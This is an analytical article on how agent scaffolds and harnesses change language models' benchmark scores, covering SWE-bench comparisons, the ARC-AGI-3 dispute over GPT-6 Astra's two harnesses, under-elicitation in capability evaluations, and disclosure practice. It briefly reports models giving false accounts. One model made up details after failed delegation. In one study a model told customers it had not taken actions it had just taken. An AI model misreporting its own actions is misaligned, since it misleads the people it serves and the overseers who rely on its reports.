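| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Liu and Han cite this work for losses of up to 29 points when a fine-tuned model moves to another scaffold. That figure is Nebius's fall from 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, but the table contains larger falls. SWE-Lego reached only 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode's parser couldn't read its calls, so most of its runs contained no usable action.

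Rigidity can't explain why Nebius scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, because mini-SWE-agent gives the model a shell and lets it decide every step. Unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop. The model Nebius was fine-tuned from already scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent. Fine-tuning then added 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, and that difference accounts for about 18 of the 29 points.

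SWE-Lego doesn't fit the unfamiliarity explanation. Its developers also trained it on OpenHands trajectories, yet fine-tuning added more in mini-SWE-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). Nex-N1 is also hard to explain by unfamiliarity, since it was trained on many formats and still scored only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning causes the differences between scaffolds, because the starting models vary less. They do vary less in percentage points, but in relative terms Qwen3-32B, a starting model, keeps only about a quarter of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the fine-tuned SWE-Lego keeps more than two-thirds. Five of the six models did worst in mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that a bare shell is simply hard for models of this size. The fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores are also published figures rather than new runs, and developers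 may have chosen favourable settings for them.

Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the models mainly lack each scaffold's planning conventions, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. In Claude Code, a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the score of another Qwen model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, from 42.8% to 57.8%. But Sonnet could explore the codebase for up to 500 turns first, so it may have supplied the diagnosis as well as the plan. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that tool formats, turn handling and context limits also differ between the scaffolds, and they didn't test these separately.

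### The vendor's own scaffold

If familiarity mattered much, we might expect a model to do best in its own vendor's scaffold. Liu and Han checked this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In DeepSeek's command-line scaffold, it solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three, and it cost slightly more per task than in any of them. One run on 45 tasks is too little to detect a moderate advantage, and a vendor doesn't necessarily train a model in the product it later sells. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed no sign of an advantage in its vendor's scaffold, and Claude Opus 5.5 had no clear one in Claude Code.

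In tests on LOCA-bench at the 128,000-token size, Zeng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 34.0% of the office tasks in a plain ReAct loop but only 26.7% in Anthropic's own agent framework. The framework offers subagents, separate model calls that work on part of a task and report back. In one kind of task, Opus 4.5 had to collect quiz and assignment details from a course website. It launched many subagents but didn't give them the tools they needed, so they found nothing. The model then had to restart and do the work itself with much of its context already full, and it made up some of the details.

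Neither restriction nor unfamiliarity easily explains this result. The framework added options and removed none, so it didn't restrict the model. Anthropic's framework also shouldn't be especially unfamiliar to a Claude model. Zeng and colleagues say the model was unfamiliar with the environment, which is plausible for the office tools but less so for the framework.

Perhaps the model was too used to delegating. On a coding task, a subagent can usually search the same files with the same tools, and a model that learned to delegate there might also do so on office tasks where delegating doesn't work. This is speculation, but it could be tested by switching off the subagents and repeating the tasks. The result might also be partly luck, since the gap is five or six tasks out of 75.

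Another comparison in the same experiment supports familiarity as an explanation. When Opus 4.5 could call its tools from code, it solved 49.3% of the tasks with Anthropic's version of that feature and 40.0% with the researchers' own version. Zeng and colleagues think Anthropic's version is probably closer to the scaffold used in Claude's training. But Anthropic hasn't published the details, so the higher score may instead be because its version is better built.

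### Telling the explanations apart

Three kinds of test give different results depending on the cause:

| Test | If the scaffold restricts the model | If the model isn't used to it |
|---|---|---|
| New format, same abilities | Little or no loss | Loss |
| Familiar format, fewer abilities | Loss | Little or no loss |
| Short instruction or training in the old scaffold | Most of the loss remains | Most of the loss disappears |

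In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the test with new formats. They rewrote the tools of a simulated environment in 31 ways and checked that every version could still produce the same underlying actions. Nine open models attempted 2,748 tasks in each version, and two closed models attempted them in a smaller selection of versions.

Reordering arguments, removing descriptions or adding a prefix to each tool's name hardly affected the open models. Merging all the tools in a domain into one lowered those models' scores by a median of 19 points, although the merged tool could do everything the separate ones could. The closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, were affected too, with each one's score varying by 32 points between equivalent versions of the tools.

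Liu and colleagues then repeated the tests but accepted calls in the wrong form if they clearly identified an action. With the merged tool, this recovered many failures by the Qwen3 and smaller Qwen2.5 models, which kept using the original tool names. The newer Qwen3.5 models almost never made that mistake. Old tool names therefore seem to be a smaller problem for newer models, although new formats can still cause other errors.

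Liu and Han's test of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without a shell is the closest to a case where the scaffold is familiar but restrictive. They also tried removing the file-editing tools and, separately, using a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. Both times, the score again stayed within one task of the normal runs. The test with the old release is especially relevant to the claim about outdated scaffolds, but these tests are also too small to rule out a moderate loss.

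Testing a step limit makes it easier to separate restriction from unfamiliarity, because a tester can change the limit without changing the tools or the format. Unfamiliar tools therefore can't explain the 24 points that the larger SWE-agent-LM lost when it was limited to ten steps. Unfamiliarity could have contributed only if the model had learned to pace itself for longer runs.

Liu and colleagues also tested short adaptation on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They first added a sentence to the prompt explaining how to make calls in each version. Separately, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of seven versions.

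| Version of the tools | Before | With one sentence | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | – | 81% |
| All tools in a domain merged | 36% | 64% | 79% |
| Methods must be looked up before each call | 7% | 52% | 75% |
| One action spread over several linked calls | 28% | 34% | 62% |

The added sentence gave the model no new tools, so the 45-point gain means that the model could already do much of the work but lacked instructions for requesting it. After training, the score with merged tools came within 2 points of the score with the original tools, so unfamiliarity probably caused nearly all of the loss. With linked calls, a 19-point gap remained. The extra calls may themselves lower the score, because each one is another chance to make a mistake.

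The training helped the model handle new combinations of the changes it had practiced on, but not new kinds of change. Training a model on six scaffolds may therefore do little to help it use a seventh that works differently.

Thangarajah and colleagues ran a similar test with complete coding scaffolds. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful trajectories from Claude Code and gave it no separate planning turn in these runs:

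| Scaffold | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, same version | 42.8% | 52.8% | +10.0 |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.6% | +1.6 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% | 39.2% | +3.8 |

Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise that the model improved everywhere, and take this as evidence of a transferable planning skill. But the gains were uneven, and most of the improvement was in Claude Code. If the model had just become better at repairing code, its scores should have risen by similar amounts. Before training, the model did better in OpenCode than in Claude Code, but training on a few hundred examples reversed that order.

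None of these studies applies the adaptation test to a strong model in a fixed pipeline. The test would also be harder to interpret there, because a model trained for Agentless can learn to choose the right files more often, and so may recover part of its score even though it still can't return to earlier steps. *Kimi-Dev*'s 60.4% in such a workflow could reflect this. A better experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one in the pipeline and one in a free loop, and test each in the scaffold it trained in. Without such an experiment, we can't say how much of o3-mini's 22-point gap between Agentless and OpenAI's internal scaffold came from the fixed steps, and how much from any practice the model had with OpenAI's tools.

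## What rigid scaffolds do to capability evaluations

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 39% in Agentless and 61% with the company's own tools, so a tester who used only Agentless would have mistaken 39% for the model's limit. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, which means measuring less capability than a model has because of how the tester ran it.

A scaffold can start to under-elicit without anyone changing it. Suppose an evaluator picks a scaffold that suits the models of 2024 and keeps it for years so that new scores can be compared with old ones. Each new, stronger model is then tested with the 100-line windows and short step limits chosen for older models. Scores may keep rising anyway, which would hide the under-elicitation.

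### Comparing models and estimating what they can do

Let C(M) be the highest score that model M reaches in any scaffold a tester could build for the same budget. The under-elicitation in scaffold S is then U(M,S) = C(M) − V(M,S). If a tester runs an older model A and a newer model B in the same scaffold, the measured progress is

V(B,S) − V(A,S) = [C(B) − C(A)] − [U(B,S) − U(A,S)]

If S holds both models back equally, both scores are too low but the difference between them is right. If S suits A and caps B, the chart understates progress. The invented pipeline from earlier, which sent one file to the repair stage, gives these numbers:

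| Scaffold | Weak model | Strong model | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline for both | 39% | 70.2% | 31.2 points |
| Free choice of files for both | 33% | 84% | 51 points |
| The better one for each | 39% | 84% | 45 points |

Running every model in a minimal scaffold makes the comparison consistent, but the second row shows that it also exaggerates progress, because the weak model needed the pipeline.

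The right row depends on the question. A company choosing between two models for an existing product needs both models' scores in that product's scaffold. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an estimate of C(M), because users may build a better scaffold than the tester did. A low score in a restrictive scaffold is weak evidence that the model can't do a task.

### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

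The best-known recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline. An agent can therefore lose points by exploring the same thing twice, even if it eventually wins.

In September 2026, the non-profit foundation behind the benchmark tested OpenAI's new model in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on games that the foundation doesn't publish, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

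| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
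| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in each scaffold and came from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between scaffolds is smallest at the maximum setting and largest at "low". ARC Prize runs each setting only once, but chance can't plausibly produce gaps this large six times in a row.

Both scaffolds leave every move to the model, but they differ in what information it retains. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts the conversation when it grows long.

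OpenAI had objected to the benchmark's memory handling about five weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded all private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI was testing, could see a record of its moves with brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to reinterpret the game every turn. Retaining the reasoning and replacing the truncation with compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth.

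OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. ARC Prize doesn't say what the Standard harness did with Astra's oldest messages, so it's unclear whether the same truncation rule still applied.

### What the adapter adds

The 36-point gap at maximum effort combines a removed restriction, an added component and an advantage from training, so capping doesn't explain all of it. Retaining the reasoning comes close to purely removing a restriction, since the scaffold stops discarding what the model has already produced. Compaction adds a summarising step. OpenAI also trains its models with both features, so the adapter is closer to their training environment.

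In the bottom row of the table, where effort was set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter raised its score by more than 61 points. So compaction, or some other difference in how the adapter stores the conversation, probably accounts for much of that gain.

Astra unexpectedly scored lower in the Standard harness at "low" effort than at "none". Perhaps with reasoning switched off it worked through more of the task in its visible notes, which were kept, while at "low" it reasoned privately and lost the result. This is only a guess, since each setting was run only once.

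Both OpenAI's headline comparison and the foundation's changed the handling of private reasoning and the management of long conversations together. Testing two more versions would separate their effects better. One would keep the private reasoning but manage long conversations as the Standard harness does, and the other would use compaction but discard the reasoning.

The case also does not show a scaffold that helps weaker models but hurts stronger ones, which the claim about old scaffolds requires. The foundation built a plain interface to treat providers alike, not to make up for weak models' mistakes. The weaker GPT-5.6 Sol also did better with the extra memory, so the plain interface held both models back. The case shows severe under-elicitation by a scaffold that most people would call minimal.

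### Which of the two numbers to compare

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because other developers' models can be tested through the same interface. The foundation says the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should need no more than that. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

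At launch, OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%. Many reports compared that with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the official test in July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two scores come from different scaffolds and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. With matching scaffolds, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, a rise of 55 points rather than 92.

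With the memory features on, the rise is similar. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% and Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort, a difference of 60 points. This comparison is rough because Sol's score comes from the public games and Astra's from the unpublished ones. The choice of scaffold changed the estimate of each model's ability far more than the estimate of progress between them, and mixing the scaffolds distorted both estimates.

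TNW also objects that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. This objection is less convincing because, as TNW acknowledges, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, applied a different criterion in July. He ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a provider's customers. He granted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

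An identical interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. According to The Decoder, the July dispute was partly about whether the foundation had connected to OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the official scores before September reflected a disadvantage for OpenAI's models that was unrelated to their ability to play.

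The comparison with people raises a similar difficulty. The human testers had no notepad, but a person remembers why they made their last move. In that respect, the adapter is closer to the human test than a scaffold that deletes the reasoning behind each move, but it may also preserve details that a person would forget.

Some critics questioned what either number means. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but asked how robust the ability is and expected many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks. The foundation also declined to call Astra an AGI. These doubts apply to the benchmark whichever scaffold the tester uses.

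ARC Prize has promised to report and label both results from now on, but a summary can still omit the labels. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, including 99.95% for GPT-6, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. The GPT-6 score must come from the adapter, while the other two predate it, so anyone who compares it with them repeats the mistake made in September.

### Fixed scaffolds and disclosure

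Other evaluators have mostly used one scaffold to compare models. Zhang and colleagues list several, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers nine benchmarks, the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard, which uses SEAL as its standard scaffold, and Epoch AI, which recommends mini-SWE-agent. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, instead ranks pairings of model and scaffold in its Coding Agent Index. TNW reports that Astra scored 67 on that index when run in Codex.

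In their May 2026 position paper, Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. In a locked protocol, testers run every model in one specified scaffold, and the ranking holds only for that scaffold. In a factorial protocol, they run several models in several scaffolds and report how much scores vary by model and by scaffold, how strongly the two interact, and how often two models change order between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues say testers should disclose how the scaffold builds the context, handles tool calls and checks outputs under either protocol, but they don't ask everyone to adopt the same scaffold.

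Its central claim is that, among frontier models of similar ability, scores on long tasks often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in SEAL, while Claude Opus 4.5's score rose 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved to Claude Code. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold.

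This argument depends heavily on its restriction to models of similar ability. If a tester first selects models that score alike, the variation between them will be small almost by definition. In repeated runs, Liu and Han also found much smaller differences among three popular scaffolds than these examples suggest. But disclosure is worthwhile even if the general claim is wrong, because a reader can't tell in advance which pairing will be the bad one.

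Huyut (2026) used the factorial protocol in *The Harness Is the Model*, running four open models in five scaffolds on 156 simulated bank cases and scoring whether they followed the bank's rules. One Qwen model ranked first among the four when a second model call reviewed its actions, and last when it had to search for the rules instead of having them in its prompt. Its scores in those two scaffolds differed by 11.5 points. For a DeepSeek model, the choice of scaffold made no detectable difference.

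The test for an interaction fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the change in ranking is only a warning. The study also measured compliance with rules rather than maximum capability. With a fixed pipeline that ran the necessary lookups in advance, each model handled at least as many cases correctly as in an ordinary loop, where the model chose its own steps.

Developers vary in how much they disclose about their evaluations. OpenAI's card for o3-mini named Agentless and also gave the score with other tools. Two Stanford researchers cited by TNW found "barely any details about the evaluation" of hallucinations in Astra's system card, not even the number of test items. OpenAI also changed several scores after publishing its launch post. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because the new figure reflected a reasoning level that customers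 can't buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

### Checking an old scaffold against a new model

A tester who has used the same scaffold for several generations can find out whether it still fits:

1. Run the new model in the old scaffold and in a minimal one, on the same tasks and with the same budget, at least twice in each.
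2. Read the records of failed runs for actions that the old scaffold blocked or cut short.
3. Remove one restriction at a time from the old scaffold and rerun it, starting with those the records point to. Then remove all the suspects together, in case one of them hides the effect of another.
4. Repeat the comparison with an older model, and again whenever a new generation arrives.

If the model scores higher with the minimal scaffold, something in the old one is lowering its score, though the cause may be clutter or an unfamiliar format rather than a restriction. If the scores are the same, the old scaffold may still be limiting the model, because the minimal one may be limiting it for another reason. This first step would have found no problem with ARC-AGI-3, because its official scaffold was already minimal. A tester should therefore also try the settings that the model's developer uses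 in its own products.

Testing the older model in step 4 shows whether the restriction has become outdated. If both models do better without the restriction, it was probably a mistake from the start. If the older model does worse without it, the chart needs to include results both with and without the restriction.

The records can narrow down what to remove first:

| What the record contains | Restriction to remove first |
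|---|---|
| Sensible commands in replies that the parser rejected | Action format |
| Calls to tools that the scaffold doesn't offer | Tool menu |
| The same file or log read again and again | Output truncation or history limit |
| A correct diagnosis after the stage that could have used it | Fixed order of steps |
| Steady progress until the run stops | Limit on steps, time or money |

These signs are not conclusive, because a model may also reread a file out of confusion or call missing tools out of habit. The tester should also read the log of executed actions, not just the model's messages. In 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's experiment, the model told the customer it hadn't taken the action it had just taken.

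After testers switch to a better scaffold, they can't directly compare new scores with older ones. Rerunning the older models in the new scaffold while they are still available is safer than running one model in both scaffolds and shifting all the older scores by the difference. The shift works only if every model gains equally, and in the invented pipeline example one model gains while the other loses.

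### Costs and overfitting

The procedure can need eight versions of the scaffold: the old one, the minimal one, five that each lack one kind of restriction, and one without any of the suspected restrictions. Running each version twice takes 16 passes. GPT-5.5 cost $1.36 per task in mini-SWE-agent, so 16 passes through SWE-bench Verified at that price would cost about $10,900 for one model. That is affordable for a laboratory but less so for a university group.

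Long interactive tests cost far more. The 12 Astra runs cost about $358,500 in total, with no repeats. Each one exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. If the foundation had enforced that limit, it would have been another restriction on the model.

A first pass can save runs by using only the tasks that failed in the old scaffold, but it has to rerun them in both the old scaffold and the new one. In one of Liu and Han's tests, 58.5% of previously failed tasks passed on a second attempt with nothing changed. A tester who reran them only in a new scaffold would have credited the scaffold with all of those passes. Small samples also miss moderate losses, so this shorter test can detect a 20-point loss from the old scaffold but can't rule out a 3-point one.

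The more serious objection is that tuning a scaffold for each model makes overfitting likely, in which case the score measures the tester's cleverness. The Decoder describes an extreme case from tests with Duke University on ARC-AGI-3. With a hand-crafted scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold evidently contained much of the solution to the first game.

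That objection applies much less to removing restrictions than to adding help. Strategies that a person writes for a particular game can give the model an answer, but a longer step limit or a retained history can't, because it contains no knowledge of the tasks. Tools that the model writes for itself fall somewhere in between. Astra, for example, built a maze solver for one game in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, and later added separate programs for combat and moving guards. The game-specific knowledge came from Astra, but ARC Prize still counts such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

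Choosing the best of several scaffold versions inflates the score even if none of them contains hints. If eight versions are equally good and reruns have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be about 2 points above their true level. Choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another avoids this. ARC Prize uses its unpublished games similarly, and watches for changes in the gap between public and unpublished scores as a sign that a model has overfitted.

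Testing on held-out tasks doesn't ensure that each model's scaffold was tuned with equal effort. A developer may spend months fitting a scaffold to its own model and an afternoon fitting one to a rival's. A tester who wants to compare models at their best can try the same number of scaffold versions for each model, with the same budget for choosing among them, and publish the common-scaffold score beside the tuned one. Readers can then see from the difference how much the common scaffold may understate each model's ability.
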